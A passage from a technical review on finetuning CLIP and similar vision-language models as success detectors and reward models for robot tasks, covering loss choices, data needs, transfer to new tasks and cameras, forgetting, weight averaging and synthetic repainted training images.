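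But if the captions repeat word for word, the correction doesn't change the loss. All the copies have the same score, so averaging over them gives back the original image term, and the caption terms add up to the same total. The repeats raise the minimum of the loss without changing the result of training. In the caption direction, the loss is lowest when all frames showing the task have equal scores, which suits a detector with a single threshold.

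In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) finetuned CLIP to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images, with one fixed caption for each of the two classes. When they removed the repeated pairs from the loss, accuracy fell by 1.3%. They take this as evidence that finetuning should match pretraining exactly. A simpler explanation for the lack of any gain is that the repeats were harmless, as the algebra suggests, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

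A real conflict arises when two differently worded captions are both true of the same frame. "The red cube is on the green cube" and "a red block sits on the green one" have different embeddings, and the loss pushes the frame away from the caption it wasn't paired with. The same happens when the robot is grasping the red cube while the blue cube is on the green one, since either fact could be the caption. Some errors of this kind are tolerable. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) trained a reward classifier using negative examples from episodes with different instructions. Some of those instructions described the same task, but the classifier still learned an effective reward.

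More varied batches reduce the number of such conflicts. *Learning from Failures* (2026) merges several image datasets before drawing batches, because one of them has only two categories. Too much variety makes matching too easy for robot data, however, because a model can find the right instruction by recognising the objects if every recording in a batch comes from a different scene. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) therefore fills half of each batch with recordings in storage order, which keeps those from the same scene together. A stacking detector needs batches of similar scenes with different arrangements, and each caption should be clearly false for all frames but its own.

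### What robot data and web data each contribute

Testing whether finetuned CLIP's accuracy comes from the robot data or from its pretraining requires removing each in turn. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) did this with images from a real robot in office kitchens. Its method, DIAL, uses CLIP to choose new captions for old recordings. People wrote two captions for each of 2,800 demonstrations, which gave 5,600 labelled episodes.

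DIAL embeds the first and last frames of a recording with CLIP ViT-B/32. A small extra network combines the two embeddings into one, which DIAL compares with the captions. Xiao and colleagues trained this network and both of CLIP's encoders with the symmetric loss, in batches of 64. Occasionally a batch contained both captions for the same recording, and the loss treated a true description as false. With random batches, this would affect only about one pair in 80.

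They compared three versions by the share of correct captions among each one's top choices:

| Version | Web pretraining | Robot data | Accuracy of chosen captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | Yes | No | Significantly lower |
| Same network from random weights | No | Yes | Significantly lower |
| Finetuned CLIP | Yes | Yes | Highest |

The first and third versions have the same pretraining, so comparing them shows the effect of the robot data. However, the first version, the published CLIP, lacks the network that combines the two frames, so part of the gain may come from that network and not from changes to CLIP itself. The second and third versions share the robot data and the architecture, so comparing them shows the effect of web pretraining. The result shows that 5,600 captions are too few to train CLIP from scratch, but pretraining might matter less with millions of robot recordings.

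The images came from a real camera, so crude rendering can't explain why frozen CLIP did badly. But the test is easier than success detection in one respect, because the operators had discarded failed demonstrations. CLIP had to choose a description of what the robot did and never had to recognise a failed attempt. Xiao and colleagues also found that robots trained on the new captions followed unfamiliar instructions better.

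A larger CLIP is an alternative to finetuning a small one. Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text*, compared the two in Meta-World. Their score uses the change between two frames, o₁ and o₂:

R = cos( f(o₂) − f(o₁), g(l) )

They calculated the score for an instruction, such as "open a drawer with a drawer handle", and for its opposite, "close a drawer with a drawer handle". An answer was correct if the higher-scoring instruction matched the direction the handle moved, so guessing gives 50%. For finetuning, they drew two frames at random and used the simulator's coordinates to decide which was closer to the goal. Each example contains a movement, its reverse and the two opposite sentences, so CLIP can't tell them apart by recognising a drawer.

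| Task | ViT-B/32 accuracy | ViT-L/14 accuracy | Finetuned ViT-B/32 accuracy | Robot success, ViT-B/32 → finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50% | 73% | 94% | 59% → 93% |
| Open drawer | 49% | 69% | 95% | 22% → 94% |
| Close door | 55% | 73% | 97% | 96% → 99% |
| Open door | 63% | 78% | 94% | 17% → 82% |
| Close window | 52% | 71% | 90% | 93% → 93% |
| Open window | 68% | 73% | 91% | 87% → 90% |

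Average accuracy was 56% for the smaller off-the-shelf model, 73% for the larger one, and 94% for the smaller one after finetuning. Shibata and colleagues chose wording that suited the two off-the-shelf models, so careless phrasing is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the finetuned model had trained on all six tasks. The test also measures the direction of movement, so a model could score 100% without being able to tell whether a half-open drawer counts as open.

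The last column shows that a robot's success can depend only loosely on CLIP's accuracy. With off-the-shelf ViT-B/32, the robot closed the door in 96% of trials, although CLIP chose the right sentence only 55% of the time. The controller also knew where the handle was and moved the gripper towards it, which may be nearly enough to push a door shut. Finetuning made a very large difference for opening a drawer or a door, where the robot has to pull.

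### How much data is enough?

The clearest evidence on data needs comes from a single simulated scene. In 2023, Di Palo and colleagues finetuned CLIP on images of a robot arm with a red, a green and a blue object. Before finetuning, CLIP gave correct and incorrect captions almost the same score. A program wrote the correct captions using object positions from the simulator, so no one had to label the images by hand. The captions took two forms, "The robot is grasping X" and "The X is on top of Y", giving nine possible captions for the three objects.

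Precision and recall rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so going from 100 pairs to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. About 1,000 pairs were enough for the researchers' purposes, at a threshold of 0.8. If the nine captions were equally common, that is about 110 images per caption, close to the 100 images per training task in the 2024 experiment on held-out tasks.

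Recall was measured at a threshold of 0.8 for every dataset size, so it can rise either because scores increase or because the model gets better at telling the scenes apart. Off-the-shelf CLIP's image-caption scores are far below 0.8, so at that threshold it would miss almost every success even if it ranked the captions perfectly. Some of the rise in recall may therefore come only from higher scores. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset size would have separated the two effects.

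The robot later stacked the same objects, so the figure of 1,000 pairs applies to a detector for one scene with known objects. It doesn't show how many pairs a new object or a new relation would need.

Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of even smaller datasets, outside robotics. They finetuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on two yes/no tasks, recognising tumour tissue and judging whether a sentence shown as an image was positive or negative:

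| Training images per class | Tumour tissue | Sentence in an image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| 16 | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 68.0% |

Training on 64 images raised accuracy by 20 points on one task and by less than 8 on the other. With the full training set, accuracy on tumour tissue reached 90%. A few dozen images can therefore clearly improve a detector and still leave it far from reliable, and results on one task poorly predict how many images another will need.

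Shibata and colleagues collected 4,000 images from each of two real robots, a wheeled robot pushing a chair under a table and an arm placing a red box next to a yellow one. Finetuning on both sets raised accuracy from 66% to 89% for the chair and from 48% to 95% for the box. Success rates over 30 trials per task rose from 43% to 83% for the chair and from 27% to 80% for the box. The larger off-the-shelf model did better than the small one with the box but worse with the chair, at 50% accuracy. In the simulator, they had used 100,000 images for the six tasks and reached similar accuracy. They didn't test smaller sets, so it is unclear whether so many were needed.

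Image counts can also make a dataset look more varied than it is, because frames from the same episode look very similar. A detector's designer should count episodes and different arrangements as well as frames.

At the other extreme, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic-CLIP*, finetuned CLIP on about 7.4 million frames from some 309,000 videos. More than two thirds of the videos came from a collection showing people handling objects. They wanted to produce general embeddings for many robot tasks and did not test success detection. When they used the model to guide a real arm in grasping single objects, the success rate was 53%, compared with 42% for ordinary CLIP.

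The additional videos probably don't account for all of these gains. Robotic-CLIP builds on Alpha-CLIP, a version of CLIP that also receives a mask marking the relevant objects. In the simulated kitchen, a robot succeeded in 1.3% of attempts with ordinary CLIP, 12.6% with Alpha-CLIP and 13.3% with Robotic-CLIP. The margins of error were about 4 points for the last two, so the videos made no measurable difference there. On the real arm, Alpha-CLIP reached 44%, so the new training explains more of the improvement. For someone who needs a detector for one table and three cubes, a small set of labelled images from that table looks more useful than millions of frames from elsewhere.

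### Does the choice of loss matter?

The contrastive loss is a good default for finetuning CLIP as a classifier. When Goyal and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classification loss on wildlife-camera photos, while still updating both encoders, results were about 2 points worse. When they kept the contrastive loss but froze the text encoder, results fell by 2.5 points. Updating the text encoder may matter even more for arrangements of objects, where CLIP's two encoders can each contain the right information and still fail to match.

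Rewards allow other losses, because a recording has an order. In a successful demonstration, later frames should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested a simple triplet loss based on this idea:

max(0, s(o_early, l) − s(o_late, l) + α)

Here o_early and o_late are two frames from the same demonstration, l is the task description and α is the margin, set to 0.3. If the early frame scores 0.25 and the late one 0.27, the loss is 0.28. It reaches zero once the late frame scores at least 0.30 higher. The loss compares two images with one description, so repeated descriptions cause no conflict.

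Earlier reward models used more complicated losses, but they also used different networks and datasets, so it was hard to tell what had helped. Roy and colleagues compared six losses by training the same starting model, SigLIP 2, with each one on the same 132 expert demonstrations from 44 Meta-World tasks. They then tested the trained models on three held-out tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

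The first test measured how often the model correctly identified which of two moments from random and imperfect attempts had the higher true reward. Guessing would give 50%. The second test measured how closely the model's scores rose with the order of the frames in expert demonstrations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Loss used for finetuning | Correct choice between two moments | Correlation with progress |
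|---|---|---|
| None (original SigLIP 2) | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| VIP, images and text | 56.1% | 0.29 |
| VIP, text only | 58.1% | 0.32 |
| TCN, text only | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 |

TCN and R3M also train the model to rank frames by time. VIP instead trains it to estimate how far each frame is from the goal, and LIV adds a contrastive loss to VIP. The three ranking losses clearly beat the others, but the differences among them are small. The triplet loss led R3M by 2.5 points in the first test and by almost nothing in the second, so the better reason to choose it is its simplicity.

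In the second test, none of the six losses produced scores that rose consistently from every camera position when the task was opening a door. The comparison doesn't include CLIP's symmetric loss on its own. LIV contains a similar term but combines it with VIP, and its training was unstable, so its low result doesn't show that the symmetric loss would do badly. Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of loss together, and adding the triplet term raised average success on five kitchen tasks only from 12.0% to 13.3%.

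The triplet loss has two weaknesses for a yes/no detector. It rewards a difference between early and late frames without setting the score for a finished task, so one threshold may not suit every task. It also never compares a frame with a wrong sentence. In a recording of a robot stacking a red cube on a green one, the last frame can score higher than the first just because the cubes are no longer apart. To learn which cube belongs on top, the detector needs examples that are wrong only in the stacking order.

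## Does finetuning on some tasks carry over to others?

Finetuning a detector on some tasks usually improves it on other tasks from the same environment, but it remains much less accurate on those than on the tasks it was trained on. Camera changes have hurt performance less than unfamiliar tasks have, at least for large pretrained models. Finetuning can also erase part of what a model learned from the web, although averaging the weights from before and after finetuning restores much of it. Most of the robot evidence comes from models related to CLIP that take video as input.

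A task can be new in several ways. For a detector finetuned on "the green cube is on the blue cube", these would all count:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "A green block sits on the blue one" |
| Object in a known relation | "The yellow cube is on the blue cube" |
| Relation or action | "The green cube is left of the blue cube" |
| View | The same stack from another camera, or with extra objects nearby |
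| Robot | Another arm, or a person's hand, builds the stack |

The held-out tasks in *Diffusion Augmented Agents* put different objects into a known relation. New combinations can be difficult even when the objects are familiar, as Lewis and colleagues found with coloured shapes.

### Unfamiliar tasks in a simulated house

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) finetuned Flamingo, a generative vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Each training example had eight frames, taken one second apart, and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Human raters supplied the yes/no answers. Finetuning changed the layers that process images and pass them to the language model, but not the language layers.

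One set of tests took place in a simulated house, with about 547,000 recordings for training. Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a detector that other researchers had built for this house. The figures are balanced accuracies:

| Test recordings | Purpose-built detector | Finetuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks, new recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Known tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
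| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Without finetuning, Flamingo scored 50% on all three. People score about 88% because raters sometimes disagree. Finetuning therefore closed nearly nine tenths of the gap between guessing and human accuracy on known tasks, and about a quarter of it on new tasks.

The new tasks were new in different ways. Some used an unseen description, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had only arcs and triangles. Others had an unseen object, such as a train engine, or an unseen action, such as hitting a candle with a pillow. Du and colleagues report one combined figure for all of them, so we can't tell whether new objects were easier than new actions.

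The purpose-built detector learned its text embeddings from the training instructions, which probably explains why it did no better than chance when a word like "square" appeared for the first time. Flamingo's language model had already learned the word in pretraining. CLIP's text encoder had too, so CLIP should share some of this advantage. But the result carries over to CLIP only in part, because finetuning CLIP often changes the text encoder as well. CLIP also only compares a finished text embedding with a finished image embedding, while Flamingo combines the question with the frames before it produces an answer.

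Generalizing was no easier with real video. On first-person recordings of people doing everyday jobs, finetuned Flamingo scored 99% on its training clips but 62% on clips from new videos.

*GIFT* (2026) applies an old reward to new objects without retraining the reward model to recognise them. It uses a language model to work out which familiar object should stand in for the new one, given what the user wants. Appearance is a poor guide to this choice, since a scrubber may look most like a paintbrush but need different treatment. The method beat matching by appearance or by word similarity, both in simulation and on a real arm. It can't add a relation that the old reward never covered.

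### New movements in Meta-World

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is closer to CLIP. It starts from CLIP's two encoders and adds a transformer that reads the embeddings of 12 frames together with the description and outputs a score. The researchers finetuned the whole model with the contrastive loss, plus a penalty whenever the score dropped from one frame to the next in a successful recording. They trained on about 1,600 successes and 1,300 failures from 40 Meta-World tasks and held out 10 other tasks.

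For each held-out task, they then scored one successful attempt and five failed ones. The successful attempt scored highest 80% of the time on average, compared with 17% for guessing. But the figure ranged from 20% to 100% across individual tasks and steps, so the average is a poor guide to performance on a new task.

The added transformer improved accuracy on 19 test scenes from another benchmark. With it, the model processed video and text together and picked the right recording 80% of the time. A version with otherwise similar training, which embedded video and text separately and compared them by cosine similarity as CLIP does, was right 60% of the time. Plain CLIP finetuned on the same data would probably have done worse on the held-out tasks too.

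*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used much less data, with five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks. The 17 test tasks looked similar but needed new movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. ReWiND puts a small trainable network on top of fixed image and text encoders (not CLIP's) and trains it to predict how much of the task is done. In a 10-frame demonstration, the targets rise from 0.1 to 1. Training also imitates failure by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot grasping a cup then appears to drop it. For example, the video might stop after frame 6 and go back through frames 5, 4 and 3, with targets of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. When a video is paired with another video's instruction, every target is 0.

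ReWiND compares its reward model with others, including LIV, which scores a single image against a sentence much as CLIP does. The figures are rank correlations on unseen tasks, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Reward model | Score rises during successful demonstrations | Ranks failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, not finetuned on these tasks | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| LIV, finetuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |
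| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without other robots' recordings | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| ReWiND without Meta-World recordings | 0.77 | 0.18 |

LIV's two rows are the most direct evidence from a CLIP-like model. After finetuning on a hundred demonstrations, its previously useless score clearly followed progress on tasks it had never trained on.

The last two rows show what each source of data contributed. ReWiND also trained on about 356,000 recordings from other robots, which helped it follow successful demonstrations of new tasks. But a detector has more need to tell failures from successes, and ReWiND could hardly do that without recordings from Meta-World.

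Video-Language Critic's negative ranking seems surprising given its 80% in the earlier test. But the tests differ, and here it was trained on only 100 demonstrations, all successful, while the training data Alakuijala and colleagues used included more than a thousand failures. Examples of failure seem to matter a lot, since ReWiND's own ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when the researchers removed the rewound videos.

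Researchers disagree about whether rewound videos are good enough examples of failure. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that reversed motion can be physically impossible and doesn't necessarily resemble real mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had answered the first objection by arguing that the score for an impossible sequence shouldn't matter, because a robot will never produce one. The second objection stands, since a cube that topples sideways off a stack, for example, doesn't look like stacking played backwards. Wang and colleagues instead labelled 418 stretches of real error in recordings of two tasks and developed their estimator for those tasks, giving up transfer to other tasks in exchange for closer supervision.

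A bigger problem for yes/no detection is that the range of ReWiND's outputs varies between unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore decided against calling an episode a success when the output passed a threshold. In their simulated experiments, robots reached a success rate of 79% on eight held-out tasks, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic, but they also received a true success signal. Alakuijala and colleagues also gave their robots the simulator's success signal, weighted 50 times as heavily as the learned score. Their robots succeeded in 72% of attempts on six held-out tasks, compared with 41% for the signal alone. In both cases, the learned score helped the robot reach the goal, but a separate signal was used to determine whether it had succeeded.

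### Rephrased instructions

Rewording a task's instruction can undo much of the benefit of finetuning. Zhang and colleagues wrote three extra instructions for each test task, for example "shut the door" alongside "close the door". Finetuned LIV's correlation with progress averaged 0.27 over the four wordings, about half its score with the original instructions. The variance between wordings was 0.28, a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the same model could track progress on a task well with one wording and badly with another.

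ReWiND averaged 0.74 over the four wordings, partly because a language model had written 5 to 10 extra instructions for each Meta-World training task. Without them, the average dropped to 0.52. Paraphrases take very little effort to produce compared with robot recordings, so finetuning CLIP on a single caption per task makes little sense if users will later type their own.

### A moved camera and extra objects

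Du and colleagues tested changes of view on a real robot arm that inserted gears of three sizes into a basket or removed them. They finetuned one Flamingo for all six tasks on about 100,000 demonstrations. For comparison, a robotics team had finetuned a separate ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, for each task. Both kinds of detector then faced a camera on the other side of the basket, and scenes with two pegs and a board added. These are balanced accuracies, averaged over the three gear sizes:

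| Scene | Insert, purpose-built | Insert, Flamingo | Remove, purpose-built | Remove, Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| Other camera | 60.7% | 90.2% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Extra objects | 81.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 83.6% |

With the new camera, the purpose-built detectors' scores fell to between 51% and 54% on three of the six tasks, which is close to guessing. Flamingo's score fell by at most 8 points on any task. With extra objects, its scores barely fell, but the purpose-built detectors were still better at recognising removals.

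The original-scene figures include all the training episodes, which inflates them somewhat and may account for part of each drop, but it can hardly explain a fall of 48 points. Du and colleagues credit Flamingo's varied pretraining, though the two systems also differ greatly in size and design. This result is more relevant to CLIP than the one on unfamiliar instructions, because Flamingo's image encoder, like CLIP, was pretrained to match images with text.

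Extra objects sometimes hurt performance. In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) finetuned a video-language model on 12 simulated robot tasks and used its score to train robots in altered scenes. Changing the camera lowered success by at most 12 points on the four tasks they report. Adding distracting objects lowered it by 20 points for pushing a box to the right and 32 for pushing a box onto a book, but didn't affect two other tasks. An extra box near the target is more confusing than a peg beside a gear.

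### From a simulator to real images, and to other robots

If CLIP could learn from simulated images and then work on real ones, nobody would have to label real frames. Di Palo and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. They trained CLIP only on simulator images of the stacking scene, and it then matched real images of a robot arm, and of a person stacking the objects by hand, with the right captions. It matched the images of the person even though the captions described a robot, as in "The robot is grasping". The same method turned a video of a person into a list of steps for the simulated robot to repeat.

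The evidence for this consists of examples, without a measurement of accuracy on a large set of real images. The relations and captions had also appeared in finetuning, so only the appearance had changed. Testing on a few hundred labelled real frames, including failed stacks, would show how often the transfer works.

Alakuijala and colleagues measured transfer in the opposite direction, training a reward model called Video-Language Critic on 698,000 recordings of real robots and using it in the simulated Meta-World. Only 0.33% of the recordings show the type of robot used in Meta-World. Over 25 tasks, robots succeeded in 63% of attempts with this reward model, compared with 58% using the simulator's success signal alone and 78% when the reward model was trained on Meta-World itself. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the 5-point gain over the success signal alone could be chance.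 On tasks that robots solved both with and without the reward model, though, they learned about twice as fast with it. Lee and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and still found large and uneven gaps between robots and scenes.

### How finetuning can damage what pretraining gave

Training changes a network only in response to the training examples. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show how this alone can cause harm. Take a tiny model with two inputs,

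f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained part and v is a new final layer, or "head". Suppose that the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and that pretraining has left b₁ = b₂ = 1. The pretrained part is then perfect, and the model only needs v = 2.

Now suppose that x₂ = 0 in every training example. If training can change only v, it ends at v = 2, and the model is right everywhere. If training can change every parameter, starting from v = 0 and taking very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model is right on every training example. But b₂ hasn't changed, because x₂ was always 0, so b₁ and b₂ are no longer in the right proportion. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

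Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers. Across ten tests, finetuning the whole network gave 85% accuracy on images like the training data, compared with 83% for training only the head. On images unlike the training data, finetuning the whole network was less accurate, at 59% compared with 66%.

CLIP is less exposed to this because its text embeddings already act as a useful head when finetuning starts, but it is still affected. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning (2023)*, ordinary finetuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its average accuracy on differently distributed images from 48.7% to 44.2%.

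The damage can also go unnoticed in tests on the finetuning tasks. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, finetuned CLIP with two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the other images. Someone who checks a success detector only on the tasks in its training data could easily choose the worse version, so it helps to keep one labelled task out of training and compare versions on it.

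How much a stacking detector loses through finetuning probably depends on the next task. Kumar and colleagues found that full finetuning can work better even on new data if the pretrained features are weak or the new data are close to the old. Both conditions may hold for a new stack of the same cubes on the same table, where off-the-shelf CLIP was near chance. They are less likely to hold when the next task involves a mug or a drawer, which CLIP could recognise before finetuning.

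### Keeping the old abilities

The simplest remedy is to average the weights. With θ₀ for CLIP's published weights and θ₁ for the finetuned ones, Wortsman and colleagues use

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

and find that α = 0.5 is close to the best choice in most of their tests. Their main results are for ViT-L/14:

| Weights | ImageNet | New photos collected like ImageNet | Paintings, sculptures and similar | Average of five shifted sets |
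|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 73.4% |
| Finetuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 76.9% |

Averaging the published and finetuned weights works because finetuning starts from the published weights and stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high all along the line between the two. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts normally produces a useless network. The old and new models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues finetuned only the final layer, each model tended to be more confident on the kind of image it handled better, so the correct model often determined the averaged prediction.

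The averaged model runs as fast as a single CLIP. As a success detector, it would need its own threshold, and it can't add an ability that both original models lack. If off-the-shelf CLIP can't identify which cube is on top, averaging may preserve its ability to recognise other objects, but it won't help with the order of the stack.

Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then the whole network. In the tiny model, v reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error to correct in the second. In their experiments, two-stage training beat ordinary finetuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on unfamiliar data. CLIP on its own has no new head, but Video-Language Critic adds a transformer that starts from random weights and trains alongside the encoders from the start. Training the transformer alone first would be easy to try.

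Zhang and colleagues kept ReWiND's encoders fixed because finetuning them sometimes hurt generalisation in early trials. They accept that fixed encoders may suit some robot tasks badly. A compromise is low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Robometer* did about as well with low-rank adaptation as with full finetuning on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, though that comparison doesn't measure what the model forgot.

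Another option is to mix other data into the finetuning set. Yang and colleagues trained Adapt2Reward on robot videos of three tasks, including opening a drawer, and tested it on four others, including closing one. A planner used its scores to choose the robot's actions:

| Finetuning data | Success on the four new tasks |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 15% |
| Robot videos of three tasks | 30% |
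| Plus human videos of the same three tasks | 45% |
| Plus human videos of three further tasks | 69% |
| Human videos of nine tasks in all | 67% |

The extra human videos in the fourth row added 24 points, even though they showed neither the robot's training tasks nor the test tasks. The underlying model had already trained on the large collection these videos came from, which includes people doing all four test tasks. The extra videos therefore probably helped more by keeping the model from forgetting what it had learned than by teaching it anything new. Yang and colleagues explain the gain the same way.

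## Can synthetic images replace examples of the unseen task?

Synthetic images can replace missing examples when the new task repeats an arrangement the robot has already recorded, but with different objects. In 2024, Di Palo and colleagues used an image generator to repaint such recordings, which made finetuned CLIP more accurate on tasks without real examples. They didn't train a version on real examples of those tasks, so their test doesn't measure how close repainted images come to working as well as real ones for training. If a simulator can arrange the objects, rendering the new task directly is usually simpler and gives more reliable labels.

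### Turning a blue cube red

Suppose a robot needs a detector for "The robot is grasping the red cube", but its recordings only show it grasping a blue one. Di Palo and colleagues use this example to explain their pipeline:

1. A language model, Gemini Pro, compares the old caption with the new one and decides whether swapping an object would make the image fit. Here it names the blue cube as the object to remove and the red cube as the one to add.
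2. The pipeline finds the blue cube in the image, crops the area around it and creates a mask of the pixels to repaint.
3. Off-the-shelf models estimate three maps from the original image: a depth map (how far away each point is), an edge map (the outlines) and a normal map (which way each surface faces).
4. Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints the masked area. This is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text. ControlNet, an add-on network, makes it follow the three maps too, so that the red cube keeps the blue one's size, position and tilt.
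5. The new image joins the finetuning set with the caption "The robot is grasping the red cube".

Nobody has to approve the swap or label the resulting image. The original image stays in the training set with its old caption. If both images are in the same batch, CLIP has to use the cube's colour to tell them apart, because almost everything else is identical.

Grasping is difficult for this method. Di Palo and colleagues note on the project's website that a gripper can hide so much of an object that the pipeline can't find it. A finished stack is easier because the gripper has usually moved away.

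To turn images of "green on blue" into images of the held-out stacking task, "red on green", the pipeline must repaint the upper cube red and the lower one green. If the basket also holds a spare red cube, the pipeline must repaint it blue. Otherwise every synthetic success would contain two red cubes, which no real image does. The paper's main text doesn't describe how the pipeline handled the spare cube.

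### Why do frames need to match?

Diffusion starts from random noise, so repainting 50 frames separately could produce 50 slightly different red cubes. To reduce these differences, the pipeline starts every frame from the same noise and lets the network use features of all the other frames while it generates each one (cross-frame attention). Neither step requires retraining the diffusion model.

Consistency matters most when the images train a policy. Di Palo and colleagues also reuse whole episodes, pairing the repainted frames with the robot's original actions. Those actions are correct only if the repainted red cube is exactly where the original blue one was. If it drifts between frames, the policy learns to reach to the wrong place.

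A detector that judges single frames is less sensitive to inconsistencies between synthetic frames. CLIP embeds each image separately, and the caption stays true if the cube is a slightly different red in the next frame. Some variation might help, since real lighting varies too. The geometry within each frame still needs to be right, because an image of one cube floating slightly above another would be a false example of stacking.

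It is unclear how much consistency between frames matters, even for policies. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) repainted each frame independently with ROSIE, an earlier system introduced in *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, and found no drop in their policy's performance. Di Palo and colleagues argue that the original actions become invalid because objects change position between ROSIE's frames, but they illustrate this with example frames and don't compare policies trained on consistent and inconsistent frames.

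### Which tasks can repainting reach?

The new object has to have the same shape as the old one, and the arrangement can't change:

| Recorded task | New task | Can repainting produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Green cube on blue cube | Red cube on green cube | Yes |
| Green cube on blue cube | Blue cube on green cube | Yes, by exchanging the colours |
| Green cube on blue cube | Mug on blue cube | No, the shape is different |
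| Green block near blue block | Green block left of blue block | No, unless the block is already on the left |
| Closed drawer | Open drawer | No |

Within these limits, the pipeline could turn one recorded stack into an example of each of the six two-cube stacks, including the reversed ones, by reassigning the three colours.

Using all six would also fix a flaw in the 2024 test, where CLIP could match every training caption to its images from the upper cube's color alone. Adding a repainted "red on blue" would make the lower cube's color necessary too.

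Newer image editors may be able to rearrange the objects in a scene. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) finetunes such editors on robot data to turn an image of the current scene into one that shows the task completed. The training sets contain about 41,000 examples from real robot recordings, and about 22,000 and 6,500 from two simulated benchmarks. The edited images are meant as goals for a robot, but they could also serve as examples for a detector. They would need closer checking than colour swaps, because an editor can put objects in the wrong place.

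### When a failed repaint becomes a wrong label

If the pipeline misses the blue cube, the finetuning set gains an image of a blue cube labelled as red. Di Palo and colleagues acknowledge on their website that incorrect segmentation causes visible errors in some of their videos. The paper's main text does not report how many repaints failed.

Even current image editors fail fairly often. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to make small changes to general images and reports that 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%) succeeded. At that rate, about 27 of 200 repaints would fail, or about 50 if each image needed two independent swaps. The 2024 pipeline used a much older generator on simpler objects, so its success rate could be quite different.

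A simple model shows when such errors do serious damage. Suppose the pipeline repaints every blue-cube image once, and a share e of the repaints come out unchanged. For every blue-cube image captioned "blue", there are then e identical-looking ones captioned "red". A model that fits these data perfectly gives the wrong caption a probability of

e/(1 + e)

At e = 0.13 this is about 12%, so the detector still clearly favors the right caption. At e = 1 it is 50%, and the detector can't tell red from blue. The average can be acceptable even if the repaint fails almost every time the gripper covers the cube, and on those frames the detector will be close to guessing.

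Successfully repainted images can also teach CLIP the wrong cue. In the 2024 test, all the training examples of the held-out task were repainted and none of the others were, so CLIP could have learned to associate traces left by the image generator with the new caption. That would not help on real images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) addresses a similar problem by passing its ordinary images through the same generator without changing their labels. The equivalent here would be to repaint some blue cubes blue and keep their captions.

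Other projects check their edits. In *Worlds in One Demo* (2026), a second model compares each repainted robot image with the original to find leftover robot parts and unintended changes. If the image fails, the system writes a corrected prompt and tries again. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) edits robot images so that they contradict the task, then shows them to human annotators together with the goal and the editing instruction. Checking 200 images at five seconds each would take one person about 17 minutes.

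Synthetic images that don't match their labels are probably worse for training than images with visible flaws. *Phantom* (2025) trains robots on videos of people after painting out the human arm. In a sweeping task, the robot succeeded 84% of the time with high-quality repainting and 76% with a crude method that left visible marks. *Phantom* tested a policy rather than a success detector, but a detector should also learn better from images of a smudged red cube than from images of a blue cube labelled red.

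### Repainting clutter into real drawers

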